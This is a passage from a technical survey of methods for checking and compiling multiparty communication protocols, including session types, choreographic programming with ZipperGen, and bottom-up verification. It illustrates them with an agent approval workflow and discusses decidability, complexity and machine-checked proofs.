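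The largest of these protocols has only 81 states and transitions combined, so the timings are weak evidence about workflows with hundreds of steps. But they show that completeness requires little computing time on the examples that researchers in this field use.

### How hard the question is

If designers may write any protocol they like, no algorithm can always decide whether it can be divided. For message sequence charts, Alur, Etessami and Yannakakis showed that the weak version of the question, which allows deadlocks, is undecidable even when the charts' loops keep the channels bounded. According to Stutz, Lohrey later proved that the version that forbids deadlocks is undecidable for charts in general.

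Lohrey also proved that the problem is decidable for a large class of charts, called globally cooperative. In these charts, the messages in each loop link all the roles that take part in it, directly or through other roles. For this class the problem is EXPSPACE-complete, which means that solving it can take memory that grows exponentially with the size of the chart. In 2023, Stutz extended the result to session types by proving that every implementable session type belongs to this class, provided that the protocol always has a way to end. This was the first proof that implementability is decidable for session types, though Stutz notes that the algorithm might not be tractable.

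Subset projection brought the problem down to PSPACE, which means deciding it takes only polynomial memory but may still take exponential time. It also removed the requirement that the protocol be able to end.

Building the local protocols can be expensive even when the protocol is simple. In an example from Li and colleagues, p sends q a series of letters, each a or b, and then d to end the series. Role q must reply with the k-th last letter. Here is a slight variation, in which p also tells a third role r when the decisive letter is coming:

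```
μt. (  p→r:more.  ( p→q:a. t   +  p→q:b. t )
     + p→r:mark.  ( p→q:a. A   +  p→q:b. B ) )

A:  k–1 further letters from p to q, then  p→q:d. q→p:a. 0
B:  k–1 further letters from p to q, then  p→q:d. q→p:b. 0
```

For k = 20 the global state machine has fewer than 50 states, but q's local state machine needs at least 2²⁰, or about a million. Because q does not see the messages to r, any letter might be the decisive one, so q must always remember the last 20. An ordinary program would keep these letters in a list of length 20, so the growth mainly affects tools that write out the local state machine in full.

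A designer who only wants to know whether the protocol is implementable does not need q's state machine. Li, Stutz and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Implementability of Global Protocols with Infinite States and Data*, replaced the two validity checks with three Coherence Conditions on the global protocol itself. Write s ~p s′ if role p cannot tell places s and s′ apart, because some runs lead to them in which p has sent and received exactly the same messages. The conditions are:

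- Send Coherence: if s ~p s′ and p can send m to q at s, then p can also send m to q at s′, possibly after exchanges that do not involve p.
- Receive Coherence: suppose s ~q s′, and q receives m from p at s but a message from another sender r at s′. Then, after the exchange with r, p's message m must not be able to reach q before q acts again.
- No Mixed Choice: if s ~p s′, then p does not send at s and receive at s′.

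Each condition compares two places at a time, whereas subset projection has to examine whole sets. This puts the problem for finite protocols in co-NP, meaning that every "no" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Here the proof is roughly a pair of places that look the same to some role, along with a run on which that role goes wrong. The problem is co-NP-complete, so no algorithm is fast on all finite protocols unless P = NP.

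Li and Wies showed in 2026 that this holds for five types of network: those with a separate queue for each pair, mailboxes, unordered delivery, one outgoing queue per sender, or a single queue for everyone. The problem remains co-NP-complete on all five even with directed choice, where every branch of a choice starts with a message to the same receiver.

Their results also help a designer who has not yet chosen a network. If a protocol works with unordered delivery, it also works with a separate queue for each pair of agents. The candidate local protocols are the same on all five networks, and only the check differs. The check for mailboxes includes a fourth condition, which rules out cases where one message gets stuck behind another. The theory does not cover queues of limited length or networks that may deliver a message twice.

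### Why one role has to make each choice

All of these procedures assume that a single role makes each choice. A designer might instead want to let either Planner start a deployment or Reviewer call a halt, whichever acts first. Stutz and D'Osualdo prove that allowing such choices makes implementability undecidable again, even for global protocols that otherwise follow the notation used here.

With a single chooser, any two runs first differ in an action by one role, and the others can learn of the difference only through messages that follow from it, so it is enough to compare pairs of places in a finite diagram. Without a single chooser, two roles can start down different branches at the same time, and each can send any number of messages before hearing from the other. Whether their actions are compatible may then depend on message sequences of unlimited length, and comparing such sequences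 can encode problems that no algorithm can solve.

Undecidability means that no procedure works for every protocol with an interrupt, though some of these protocols can still be checked. A designer who wants a guaranteed answer has to give the decision to one role, for instance by having Planner ask Reviewer before each step.

Stutz studied a more lenient version of the problem, in which a role may read messages from different senders in the order they arrive. This makes some broken protocols implementable, but then no algorithm can decide in general whether a protocol is implementable.

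### Protocols that carry data

So far messages have been fixed words. Real agents also exchange values such as prices, file names and budgets, and the rules refer to them. The protocol may then have infinitely many states, so it may be impossible to construct the candidates first. The Coherence Conditions still apply, because they refer only to the global protocol.

Li, Stutz and colleagues (2025) implemented the conditions in a tool in *Sprout*. In their main example, two bidders want to share the cost of a book. The first bidder asks the seller for the price and is the only bidder to learn it. The two then exchange rising bids until their sum covers the price or the second bidder gives up. One version also requires every bid from the second bidder to be below the price.

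Sprout rejects this version because the second bidder's bid violates Send Coherence. A bid of 25 is allowed if the price is 30 but forbidden if it is 20, and the second bidder cannot tell these cases apart because it does not know the price. The protocol's branches are not the problem. Li and colleagues suggest either dropping the limit or telling the second bidder the price before the bidding starts. With either change, Sprout reports after about 19 seconds that the protocol is implementable.

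Constraints on the data in messages can also make a protocol divisible. In an example from the 2024 paper, a role receives numbers from two senders in an order that depends on the branch, much like Executor with its two "go" messages. Changing one constraint from y > x to y = x + 2 repairs the protocol without an extra message, because the receiver can then tell which branch was taken by whether a number is odd or even.

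More expressive rules make it harder to decide whether a protocol can be divided. The problem is PSPACE-complete for finite protocols written compactly with variables and conditions, and undecidable for infinite ones. Sprout translates the conditions into logical queries and passes them to a solver, MuVal. If MuVal cannot settle the queries, Sprout reports an inconclusive result. In Li and Wies's tests, checks took on average about 7 seconds with separate queues and 13 with unordered delivery, excluding protocols on which any check timed out. The slowest protocol that Sprout could decide with separate queues took about four minutes, and Sprout reached no answer on two others.

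### How far to trust the proofs

The case for this view depends on the algorithm always giving the right answer, and researchers have been wrong about such algorithms before. A system is synchronisable if its agents can send the same sequences of messages whether the messages wait in queues or pass directly from sender to receiver. Several papers claimed that an algorithm could decide this by examining only short queues, and work on choreographies used their results. *Synchronizability of Communicating Finite State Machines is not Decidable* (Finkel and Lozes, 2017) gave counterexamples and proved that the question is undecidable when each pair of agents has its own queues.

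An earlier version of the 2023 paper on subset projection also had an error. It claimed that implementability is PSPACE-hard, but Li and colleagues withdrew the claim after finding a mistake in the proof. The procedure did not depend on this claim. Given the later co-NP result, the claim could be true only if co-NP and PSPACE were equal, which most complexity theorists doubt.

Li and Wies, in *Certified Implementability of Global Multiparty Protocols* (2025), used a computer to check the central theorem, that a protocol is implementable exactly when it satisfies the Coherence Conditions. Their proof is about 15,000 lines long and written in Rocq, a program that verifies every step of a proof. While writing it, they found a subtle flaw in how the original paper defined infinite executions. The old definition required an infinite execution to match one infinite run throughout, but the corrected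 one requires only that every finite beginning match some run. The theorem still holds with the corrected definition and now also covers protocols with infinitely many roles. In 2026 they extended the Rocq proof to other networks.

*Formally Verified Liveness with Multiparty Session Types in Rocq* (Yoshida and van Glabbeek, 2026) presents the first machine-checked proof of a related guarantee, liveness, for session types in which sender and receiver act at the same moment. The proof is about 14,000 lines long and does not cover agents with message queues.

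The theorem is probably the most reliable part of this approach because it has been proved in Rocq. The proof does not cover Sprout's code or MuVal, the solver Sprout uses. While building Sprout, Li and colleagues found that two of MuVal's modes could return wrong answers, depending on the order of definitions in a query. MuVal's developers have since fixed the bug.

### When a planner writes the protocol at run time

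The main objection concerns multi-agent systems in which a planning agent decides at runtime who does what and who reports to whom, so no engineer sees the protocol in advance. Deleting one apparently redundant message was enough to break the approval protocol, and changing the network can break a protocol even if its text stays the same. It seems unrealistic to expect a planner to satisfy such a subtle condition in every plan.

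The reply is that the planner does not have to get the protocol right at the first attempt, because if a draft fails, the counterexample shows where to repair it. For the approval protocol, the three-event run shows that Reviewer is the role that lacks information and that it should not have been able to send "approve-rollback". Sprout likewise reports the states and transitions at fault. For finite protocols of the size tested so far, the check takes milliseconds, so a planner could make many attempts. For protocols with data, the check may take minutes or remain inconclusive, and the system then needs a default, such as refusing to start.

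Choosing a repair is harder than finding the fault. The bidding protocol becomes implementable if the second bidder learns the price, but the seller may have wanted to keep the price from that bidder. The approval protocol passes both checks if Reviewer always sends "approved", but it is then a poor safeguard. A planner searching for the smallest change that satisfies the checker could easily choose this repair, since it needs no extra message.

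## Second view: write protocols in a language where division always works

Supporters of the second view restrict the language so that every choice has a named owner. The compiler makes just one kind of repair, which is to insert control messages, added only to tell the other affected roles which branch the owner chose. Projection then succeeds on every protocol the language can express, so nobody has to check a protocol and then search for a repair.

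### One line for sending and receiving

The idea comes from choreographic programming, where the global text contains the whole program, including what each role computes. *HasChor* (Shen, Kashiwa and Kuper, 2023) illustrates the benefit with a buyer and a bookseller. The buyer sends a title, the seller replies with the price, the buyer says yes or no, and after a yes the seller sends a delivery date. If two people write the two programs separately and one forgets the line that sends the buyer's yes, the seller waits for a decision while the buyer waits for a date. In a choreography, a single line, `(buyer, title) ~> seller`, produces both the send and the matching receive, so neither can be left out. Carbone and Montesi proved that, under some simple restrictions, programs projected from their choreographies cannot deadlock.

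Even when every send is paired with a receive, a role may not know which branch it is in. *Now It Compiles!* (Cruz-Filipe and Montesi, 2023) gives the example of a buyer who makes an offer. If the seller accepts, it sends the product, and otherwise it does nothing, so the buyer cannot know whether to keep waiting. A state machine can let the buyer finish and still accept a late message, but an ordinary program has to determine when to stop. Choreography researchers call this the problem of knowledge of choice.

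They disagree about who should solve it. Carbone and Montesi leave it to the programmer. Their projection adds no messages and relies on merging, so it can still fail. In one of their protocols, p tells q where a third role r should send a number, but nobody tells r. In their solution, the programmer leaves the protocol unchanged and runs a second conversation alongside it, in which q passes the choice on to r.

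HasChor, a library for the programming language Haskell, does this automatically. Its conditional, `cond`, sends the value that decides the branch to every other participant, so the buyer's yes or no reaches the seller without a separate line of code. *Amending Choreographies* (2013) describes an earlier method that also adds messages automatically. For each problematic choice, it picks a dominant role and has that role inform the others.

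### Every decision has an owner

Bollig and colleagues brought this approach to language-model agents with ZipperGen. They argue that designers simply want to write a workflow and run it. Their language has six constructs:

```
P ::= ε                               do nothing
    | msg A(x) → B(y)                 A sends x, and B stores it in y
    | act A: y = f(x)                 A computes f(x) and stores the result in y
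    | P1 ; P2                         P1, then P2
    | if c@B then P1 else P2          B evaluates c and picks a branch
    | while c@B do P1 exit P2         B evaluates c before each round;
                                      P1 is the round, P2 follows the last one
```

The annotation @B makes B the owner of the decision. A type checker confirms that every message fits its receiver and that every condition uses only variables its owner has, so a bidder cannot own a condition that uses a price it has never received.

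To find out whom the owner must inform, the compiler collects the roles that occur in each part of the workflow:

```
roles(ε)                          = { }
roles(msg A(x) → B(y))            = {A, B}
roles(act A: y = f(x))            = {A}
roles(P1 ; P2)                    = roles(P1) ∪ roles(P2)
roles(if c@B then P1 else P2)     = {B} ∪ roles(P1) ∪ roles(P2)
roles(while c@B do P1 exit P2)    = {B} ∪ roles(P1) ∪ roles(P2)
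```

Bollig and colleagues call these participation sets. Projection then goes through the text once for each role r:

```
msg A(x) → B(y)      r = A:      send x to B
                     r = B:      receive y from A
                     otherwise:  nothing

act A: y = f(x)      r = A:      y = f(x)
                     otherwise:  nothing

P1 ; P2              (P1 for r) ; (P2 for r)

if c@B then P1 else P2,   where R = roles(P1) ∪ roles(P2), without B

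                     r = B:      if c then  send true to all of R ;  (P1 for B)
                                      else  send false to all of R ; (P2 for B)
                     r in R:     receive z from B ;
                                 if z then (P1 for r) else (P2 for r)
                     otherwise:  nothing
```

A loop works like a repeated conditional. The owner sends "true" to all of R before each round and "false" when it leaves the loop. Each control message also carries a tag that identifies its conditional or loop. Ordinary messages cannot carry such tags, so no agent can confuse them with control messages.

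Unlike classical projection, this procedure never has to merge two pieces into one. A role that takes part in either branch receives the choice and keeps both pieces.

The language limits which protocols designers can write. Each choice must belong to one role, so designers cannot leave it to whichever role acts first. Every receive must also name its sender, so an agent cannot take whichever of two answers arrives first. Bollig and colleagues list a more flexible order of receiving as future work.

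### The broken approval protocol, repaired by the compiler

In ZipperGen's language, with slightly simplified notation, the broken approval protocol becomes:

```
if ready@Planner then
    msg Planner("deploy") → Executor("deploy") ;
    msg Reviewer("approve-deploy") → Executor("approve-deploy")
else
    msg Planner("rollback") → Executor("rollback") ;
    msg Reviewer("approve-rollback") → Executor("approve-rollback")
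```

Planner owns the choice. Executor and Reviewer both occur in the branches, so R = {Executor, Reviewer}, and the rules produce these local programs:

```
Planner     if ready then
                send true to Executor ;   send true to Reviewer ;
                send "deploy" to Executor
            else
                send false to Executor ;  send false to Reviewer ;
                send "rollback" to Executor

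Reviewer    receive z from Planner ;
            if z then  send "approve-deploy" to Executor
                 else  send "approve-rollback" to Executor

Executor    receive z from Planner ;
            if z then  receive "deploy" from Planner ;
                       receive "approve-deploy" from Reviewer
                 else  receive "rollback" from Planner ;
                       receive "approve-rollback" from Reviewer
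```

Reviewer can no longer guess wrong, because it has to read Planner's choice before it sends anything. Every run now takes four messages: two control messages, plus Planner's instruction and Reviewer's approval. The manual repair, in which Planner sends Reviewer the same word it sends Executor, takes three.

The extra message is the control message to Executor, which would have learned the decision from "deploy" or "rollback" anyway. The compiler adds it because it checks only whether a role takes part. A designer who knows this can delete Planner's two instructions from the workflow, since the control message conveys the same decision, and get back to three messages. Without that knowledge, a designer may compile the hand-repaired protocol with ZipperGen and end up with five.

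### Why some control messages are unavoidable

Bollig and colleagues use a small loop to show that a compiler cannot always do without extra messages:

```
while heads@A do  ( act A: heads = toss() ;  act B: b = step() )  exit ε
```

A tosses a coin until it lands tails, and B has to take one step per round. The workflow contains no messages, so B cannot know how many rounds there were. Any correct implementation has to send B that information. ZipperGen sends B one message before each round and one at the end.

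Bollig and colleagues overstate the need for a signal when they say every round requires one. A could toss and count on its own, then send B the total, and B could take that many steps in a separate loop. In ZipperGen, this version needs one message regardless of the number of rounds, because each loop involves only its owner. However, B cannot start until A has finished.

Control messages can also be necessary when every role does receive ordinary messages. In the following workflow, adapted from Bollig and colleagues, a planner decides whether its plan needs a human review:

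```
act Planner: (plan, risky) = draft(task) ;
if risky@Planner then
    msg Planner(plan) → Reviewer(plan) ;
    act Reviewer: critique = assess(plan) ;
    msg Reviewer(critique) → Orchestrator(critique)
else
    act Planner: note = log_skip(plan) ;
msg Planner(plan) → Executor(plan) ;
act Executor: result = carry_out(plan) ;
msg Executor(result) → Orchestrator(result) ;
act Orchestrator: summary = summarise(critique, result)
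```

The last four lines follow the conditional and belong to both branches. Suppose each agent polls its channels and handles the first message it finds. Planner sends the plan to Reviewer and then moves on to Executor, which may finish before Reviewer has opened the plan. Orchestrator then finds a result but no critique. If it continues, it writes its summary with the default entry "no review" while a review is in progress. If it waits, the critique may never arrive.

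ZipperGen has Planner tell Reviewer and Orchestrator which branch it chose. If there is a review, Orchestrator reads the critique before taking the result from its channel. Executor gets no control message because it acts only after the conditional and does the same work whichever branch was chosen.

### What the proofs establish

Bollig and colleagues describe an execution as a chart: one sequence of events for each role, plus the matching of sends to receives. Write ⟦P⟧ for the charts that a workflow P allows, ⟦D⟧ for the complete charts of the projected programs, and erase for the operation that deletes all control messages. For every well-typed workflow they prove two statements:

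1. For every chart M in ⟦P⟧ there is a chart M′ in ⟦D⟧ with erase(M′) = M.
2. For every chart M′ in ⟦D⟧, erase(M′) is in ⟦P⟧.

The charts are therefore equal once the control messages are erased. This is slightly weaker than protocol fidelity as defined at the start, because a chart fixes the order of two events at different roles only if a chain of messages connects them. In the broken approval protocol as written, no such chain connects Planner's decision to Reviewer's approval, so in some executions Reviewer approves a deployment before Planner chooses one. After projection, Reviewer has to wait for Planner, so these orderings never occur, even though the erased charts are the same. Any safety property of the workflow still holds, because the running system produces only executions that the workflow allows.

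Such extra waiting is easy to overlook. *A Core Model for Choreographic Programming* (2015) presents a procedure that repairs choreographies by adding control messages. The paper says it is "immediate" that the repaired version behaves like the original, since the new messages do not change any stored data. When Cruz-Filipe and Montesi tried to check this with the proof assistant Coq, the proof failed and led them to a counterexample. The added messages create dependencies that the original does not have. They then proved a weaker statement.

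The difficult part of ZipperGen's proof concerns sequences. In P1 ; P2, the agents do not all move from P1 to P2 at the same time. In the review workflow, for example, Executor may have finished its work after the conditional while Reviewer is still inside the conditional. Bollig and colleagues handle this with what they call the Zipper lemma. In any partial run where some agents have finished their part of P1 and started on P2, the remaining agents can always complete P1 without changing anything the others have already done.

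Applying the lemma to a whole workflow with nothing after it shows that every partial run can continue to a complete one, so the workflow is deadlock-free. Bollig and colleagues checked all their results with the proof assistant Lean. The Lean version of the equality explicitly assumes that ordinary messages never use control tags.

The local programs also stay small. Let |P| be the number of constructs in the workflow and n the number of roles. Each construct adds at most one construct to each local program, for at most n|P| across all roles. Each decision adds at most two lists of control messages to its owner's program, one for each outcome, with at most n – 1 messages per list. The total size of the local programs is therefore at most n|P| + 2(n – 1)|P|, or O(n|P|).

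Subset projection has no such bound, as the example with the k-th last letter showed. In ZipperGen, if p owned the choice of the decisive letter, q would receive an additional control message about it and would only have to store one letter instead of keeping track of every possibility.

The guarantees apply to finite runs and assume that every loop ends. When a partial run stops just before a loop, the proof completes the run by letting the loop's owner leave at once, which a real owner may never do. The theorem covers the looping approval protocol only if Planner eventually rolls back, so it does not apply to a service that deploys forever.

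Bollig and colleagues also make no claim about fairness. Deadlock freedom means that a way to finish exists, but a scheduler may still never run an agent that is ready to act. *Procedural Choreographic Programming* (Cruz-Filipe and Montesi, 2018) gives an example with two pairs of processes in an endless loop, where one pair can exchange messages forever while the other pair, although ready, never gets a turn.

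### Model calls and human approvals

None of this requires knowing what a language model will answer. In `act A: y = f(x)`, the function f can be a model call, a tool call, ordinary code or a question to a human. The theory treats f as opaque and assumes only that it returns a value of the right type. If a model has to return a plan and a yes or no, the projected programs have a branch for each answer. The theory doesn't cover whether the plan is good, so ZipperGen's website limits its guarantee of deadlock freedom to "the coordination layer".

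A human approval is an action like any other, and projection preserves its place in the order. But the designer has to create that order, because a semicolon orders only what a single role does. Consider this workflow:

```
msg Planner(plan) → Reviewer(plan) ;
msg Planner(plan) → Executor(plan) ;
act Reviewer: ok = approve(plan) ;
act Executor: status = deploy(plan)
```

It looks as if Executor deploys after the approval. But no message passes from Reviewer to Executor, so Executor can deploy as soon as it has the plan. To prevent this, we make Reviewer the owner of the decision by changing the last line:

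```
if ok@Reviewer then  act Executor: status = deploy(plan)  else ε
```

Executor now has to wait for a control message from Reviewer and deploys only if the message is "true", so the control message is itself the approval. ZipperGen stores pending human tasks and completed answers in a database, so after a restart the workflow continues without asking the reviewer again.

In their longest example, Bollig and colleagues have two language models diagnose a patient. A user sends both models the patient's notes and a suspected diagnosis, such as sepsis. Each model assesses the case before it receives anything from the other. The second model then sends its verdict to the first, which controls a loop that continues until the two agree or reach a maximum number of rounds. In each round they exchange verdicts and reasons, reconsider, and compare again. If they still disagree at the end, the user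 gets the answer "unknown".

With k rounds of discussion, this takes 4k + 5 messages, of which k + 1 are control messages from the first model's program to the second's. The user takes no part in the loop and gets no control messages. The workflow cannot deadlock, and its text shows that the first two assessments are independent. The limit on the number of rounds depends on the function that counts them, and the two models can still agree on a wrong diagnosis.

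### What the extra messages cost

Control messages can double the traffic. The earlier protocol in which only deployments go through Reviewer to reach Executor takes two messages per run, but ZipperGen uses four. In a loop, every participating role receives a control message each round and another at the end.

Compilers can add fewer messages. The repair procedure from *A Core Model for Choreographic Programming*, called amendment, first tries to merge each role's pieces and adds a message only where merging fails. In the broken approval protocol, it would inform Reviewer but not Executor, which brings the total back to three. But full merge can fail unnecessarily, as it does where Executor listens to either Planner or Reviewer, and amendment would then add a message that Executor does not need.

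Control messages that programmers add by hand also increase communication. In Cruz-Filipe and Montesi's sorting program, one process distributes the elements of a list among three others. For each element, it sends one value and three control messages, because the two processes that get no value still need a message telling them to skip the round. Where message overhead is a concern, Cruz-Filipe and Montesi suggest that the first process split the list locally and send each of the others a single message.

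They object on principle to compilers that add messages. Besides adding overhead, they argue, the messages can leak information, and "maybe it is actually important" that some processes do not learn of a decision. Suppose Planner sometimes submits a dummy plan to test whether Reviewer is paying attention. Reviewer does the same work in either case, so even plain merge accepts the protocol, and Reviewer does not learn which plans are tests. If the designer writes Reviewer's steps inside the conditional, however, ZipperGen sends that information to Reviewer's program. The program stores it in a variable that no action in the workflow can read, so it does not end up in the model's prompt, but anyone who operates the program can see it. The designer can avoid the leak by moving Reviewer's steps out of the conditional, but has to notice the leak first.

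HasChor reveals more because its conditional sends everyone the full value on which the choice depends, according to *We Know I Know You Know* (2024). In one of HasChor's own examples, a database server forwards a client's whole request to all participants when a single bit would be enough to choose the branch. *We Know I Know You Know* calls this dangerous for any application concerned with security or privacy. *Efficient, Portable, Census-Polymorphic Choreographic Programming* (2024) reduces the exposure with conclaves, which are parts of a choreography restricted to a listed group. A choice made inside a conclave goes only to its members, so a group of servers can synchronise their data without sending the client anything. ZipperGen's participation sets have a similar effect, but the compiler works them out from the text.

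Session-type projection adds nothing to the protocol, but it may reject it. Rejecting the broken approval protocol is useful because the designer then has to consider what Reviewer should know. ZipperGen instead automatically adds the communication needed to tell Reviewer the decision. This is convenient when Reviewer should obviously know the decision, as it should here, but risky when somebody had a reason to withhold it.

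The protocol also relies on the owner of a decision to make it correctly. In the review workflow, Planner writes the plan and decides whether it needs a review. If the model behind Planner wrongly outputs "no", the projected programs all follow that answer and nobody reviews the plan. A designer can reduce this risk by giving the decision to another role or by computing the condition with ordinary code. The medical example uses ordinary code, a simple function that checks whether the two verdicts agree.

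ZipperGen runs all the local programs itself, so every role receives the same choice. If different companies ran their own agents, Planner's program could send "true" to Executor and "false" to Reviewer, and neither could detect this from the control message alone. The hand-made repair has the same weakness, because Planner could send the other two roles different words.

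## Third view: check the agents' local protocols together

ZipperGen compiles and runs the program of every role. When several companies supply the agents, no single party is in a position to do that, and each agent already has its own behaviour before anyone has described the whole system. Deniélou and Yoshida (2013), in *Multiparty Compatibility in Communicating Automata*, found that in practice descriptions of the individual parties usually exist, either as service interfaces or because a tool can infer them from the code. Supporters of the third view collect these local protocols, check by computer whether the group has the property they want, and then check each program against its own local protocol. They need neither a global protocol nor a projection. Researchers call this approach bottom-up, and call starting from a global protocol top-down.

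### Exploring the joint states

Scalas and Yoshida (2019), in *Less Is More*, gave the bottom-up method its present form. In the basic version exchange is synchronous: no message waits in a channel, and an exchange happens only when sender and receiver are both ready. A joint state then records only how far each role has got. The three hand-written local protocols for the approval protocol have six joint states:

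```
1 → 2   Planner→Executor: deploy
1 → 4   Planner→Executor: rollback
2 → 3   Planner→Reviewer: deploy
3 → 6   Reviewer→Executor: approve-deploy
4 → 5   Planner→Reviewer: rollback
5 → 6   Reviewer→Executor: approve-rollback
```

Scalas and Yoshida call a set of local protocols safe if every joint state it can reach meets this condition:

```
whenever  p is ready to send q any one of the messages in I
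and       q is ready to receive from p any one of the messages in J:     I ⊆ J
```

Message contents must also match, so that a role that should receive a number never receives text. "Safe" here means only that no messages are mismatched, which is narrower than the general definition of a safety property.

All six states pass. The broken protocol, where Planner no longer writes to Reviewer, has four joint states, which match the four places in its global text. The check fails after Planner tells Executor to deploy, because Reviewer can then send either approval but Executor accepts only "approve-deploy". Comparing only the agents' opening moves would have missed this, because Executor is still listening to Planner at the start.

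A check for deadlocks alone would have passed the broken protocol. The joint states include only exchanges on which both sides agree, so the only step after "deploy" is the correct approval, and every path ends with all three roles finished. Safety doesn't rule out deadlocks either. If p waits for q, q waits for r and r waits for p, no message is mismatched, because no role is ready to send one.

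Users therefore combine several conditions. Scalas and Yoshida write each as a formula for a model checker, a program that tests whether a formula holds for a system of states and steps. Deadlock freedom looks roughly like this:

```
νZ. (  if no exchange is possible, no role still has anything to send or receive
       and, after every possible exchange, Z  )
```

The νZ requires the condition to hold again after each exchange, however long the system runs. Their tool, mpstk, hands such formulas to an existing model checker. They tried it on four protocols with 37 to 442,369 states, and checking each property took about one second on each protocol. The largest protocol took no longer because the formulas follow only completed exchanges and so skip much of the state space. Researchers continue to build on the safety condition; *Model Checking Probabilistic Multiparty Session Types* (2026),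 for instance, uses it in a probabilistic setting.

### A gap in the earlier proofs

Scalas and Yoshida also had a theoretical reason for giving up global protocols. Proving that type-checked programs never go wrong requires a condition that holds at the start and is preserved by every step. Earlier papers used consistency, which means that any two roles' local protocols match once everything about third parties is deleted, with a receive on one side for every send on the other. Full merge, unlike plain merge, doesn't guarantee consistency.

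The approval protocol is inconsistent. If we delete Planner's messages, Reviewer still chooses which of two approvals to send. Executor is left with two pieces, one that accepts only "approve-deploy" and one that accepts only "approve-rollback", and the definition of consistency has no rule for combining them. Nothing then shows that Reviewer and Executor are always in the same branch. A proof that relies on consistency therefore does not cover this protocol, even though the protocol works.

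*Multiparty Session Types, Beyond Duality (Abstract)* (2017) had already pointed out that the standard theorem holds only under this kind of restriction. Scalas and Yoshida listed five papers, some co-written by Yoshida, that used full merge and overlooked the requirement. They reproved the theorem using their safety condition instead of consistency. Local protocols produced by full merge are always safe, so the new proof also repaired the older results.

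*Less is More Revisited* (Hou, Yoshida and Kuhn, 2024) argues that projection with full merge and the theorem were correct and only the published proofs were wrong, although later authors often took the finding to mean that the projection was unsound. The paper gives a new proof that keeps the global protocol. The proof's central condition, called association, is that each role's local protocol must be a subtype of its projection. This means that the local protocol accepts at least the messages that the projection accepts and sends only messages that the projection sends.

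The approval protocol shows why they don't require the two to be equal. Once Planner has told Executor to deploy, this much of the global protocol remains:

```
Planner→Reviewer: deploy.  Reviewer→Executor: approve-deploy.  0
```

Its projection onto Reviewer accepts only "deploy". The actual Reviewer has not received anything yet and would still accept "rollback". The two are no longer equal after one step, but association still holds because Reviewer accepts more than it now has to. Hou and colleagues prove that, for synchronous exchange, association continues to hold after every step and implies safety, deadlock freedom and liveness. They also found a flaw in Scalas and Yoshida's definition of liveness for programs, which a program could meet even when no communication was possible.

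The old gap is therefore no longer a reason to avoid global protocols.

### Queues and growing state spaces

Real agents rarely wait for each other before sending messages. Brand and Zafiropulo proved in 1983 that no algorithm can always decide whether a system with unlimited channels deadlocks, even if the system has only two finite state machines. An unlimited channel can store any amount of data, so the two machines can carry out any computation. With such channels, the method fails on the looping approval protocol. The protocol has six joint states under synchronous exchange but infinitely many with unlimited channels, because Planner can send any number of messages before Reviewer reads them.

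Scalas and Yoshida offer three ways round this:

- Require consistency, which is easy to check but excludes the approval protocol.
- Check the system under synchronous exchange. They prove that local protocols that are live there are also live with queues, which covers the looping approval protocol.
- Choose a number n and check whether more than n messages can ever be waiting. If not, the system has finitely many states and a model checker can explore them.

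The last option helps with two agents that each send a greeting before reading the other's. Under synchronous exchange they deadlock immediately, but with queues both agents finish, and at most two messages are ever waiting.

Deniélou and Yoshida found a condition, multiparty compatibility, that applies directly to queues. It concerns state machines in which each state only sends to one role or only receives from one role. For each machine, the check tests whether the other machines can always perform the matching steps, if necessary after exchanging messages among themselves. It only has to cover the finitely many configurations with at most one message in each channel. The broken approval protocol fails this check too. If a system passes, its guarantees hold for unlimited channels, and an algorithm can construct a global protocol from the machines.

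Adding agents still makes the check slower. Castro-Perez and colleagues point out that the joint state space can grow exponentially, since each new agent may multiply the number of states. The slowdown varies by protocol. In Pischke and Yoshida's *Sound and Complete Characterisations of Liveness by Multiparty Global Protocols* (2026), going from four roles to seven raised mpstk's time from 0.22 to 4.37 seconds on a protocol that implements a binary counter, while going from five roles to seven raised it only from 0.27 to 0.59 seconds on one that distributes work and collects the results. Much of the shorter times is probably start-up, since mpstk needs about 0.2 seconds even for two roles playing ping-pong. Pischke and Yoshida's most powerful projection took at most 3 milliseconds on all but one of their global protocols, not counting the work of writing those protocols.

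Castro-Perez and colleagues avoid the joint state space by keeping the global protocol and dropping the local ones. Their type checker compares each program directly with the global protocol. A program must handle every message it may receive under the protocol, may choose which of its allowed messages to send, and must still conform to the protocol after any exchange between other agents. No Reviewer program can pass this check for the broken approval protocol, because a program that sends "approve-deploy" would also have to conform after Planner has chosen a rollback. The method handles all four test protocols from *Less Is More*, checking one program at a time. Castro-Perez and colleagues present it as the first to do so, but Pischke and Yoshida reply that earlier projections could already handle those protocols.

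### Both methods accept the same live systems

Researchers had generally assumed that bottom-up checking accepts more systems than any method based on projection. Pischke and Yoshida proved that for live systems it does not. If a group of programs passes the bottom-up check for safety and liveness, some global protocol exists against which the same programs pass the top-down check, and the converse holds too. The theorem has six conditions:

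- Exchange is synchronous.
- The property is safety plus liveness. Liveness means that on every run with fair scheduling, a role waiting to send or receive eventually finds its partner ready.
- The type checker allows a program to accept more messages, and send fewer, than its local protocol lists.
- The global protocol is balanced: at every point, any role that may still appear must eventually appear, whichever branches the others choose.
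- Projection uses coinductive full merging. This extends full merge by closing a loop when the same pieces come round again, which is what the odd-even protocol needs.
- There is a single conversation, and no agent hands its place in it to another.

Both methods also use a notation in which a role can wait for messages from only one sender at a time. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the protocol in which Planner tells Executor about rollbacks and Reviewer tells it about deployments.

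Deadlock freedom cannot replace liveness here, as a test protocol from *Less Is More* shows. Alice asks a store for a price and then asks Bob to share the cost. If Bob agrees, Alice buys. If Bob refuses, Alice can make another offer or cancel, and the store waits for the outcome. The local protocols never deadlock, because Alice can cancel after any refusal. But Alice's program can conform to its local protocol without ever cancelling, and if Bob's program always refuses, the store waits forever. The bottom-up check rejects this protocol because it is not live, and the top-down check rejects it because it is not balanced. Workflows with an agent that is needed only in emergencies often have the same structure, so the equivalence is of little use for them. Designers can still check such workflows for deadlocks.

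The proof gives an algorithm that constructs the missing global protocol from the local ones. The algorithm starts from the first joint state, goes round the roles in a fixed order, picks the next one that can send, and writes down its exchange. It then continues separately for each possible message. When it returns to an earlier joint state with the same role next in turn, it writes a jump back to that point. Taking the roles in turn ensures that when two pairs of agents work independently, the global protocol includes both pairs' exchanges. From the six joint states of the approval protocol, the algorithm recovers the original two lines.

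For n roles, local protocols of total size s and at most b alternatives per choice, exploring the states takes time O(n²·b·sⁿ). This bound grows exponentially with the number of roles, and measured times also rose steeply. For the protocol that distributes work, synthesis took 0.32 seconds with five roles, 4 seconds with six and 32 seconds with seven.

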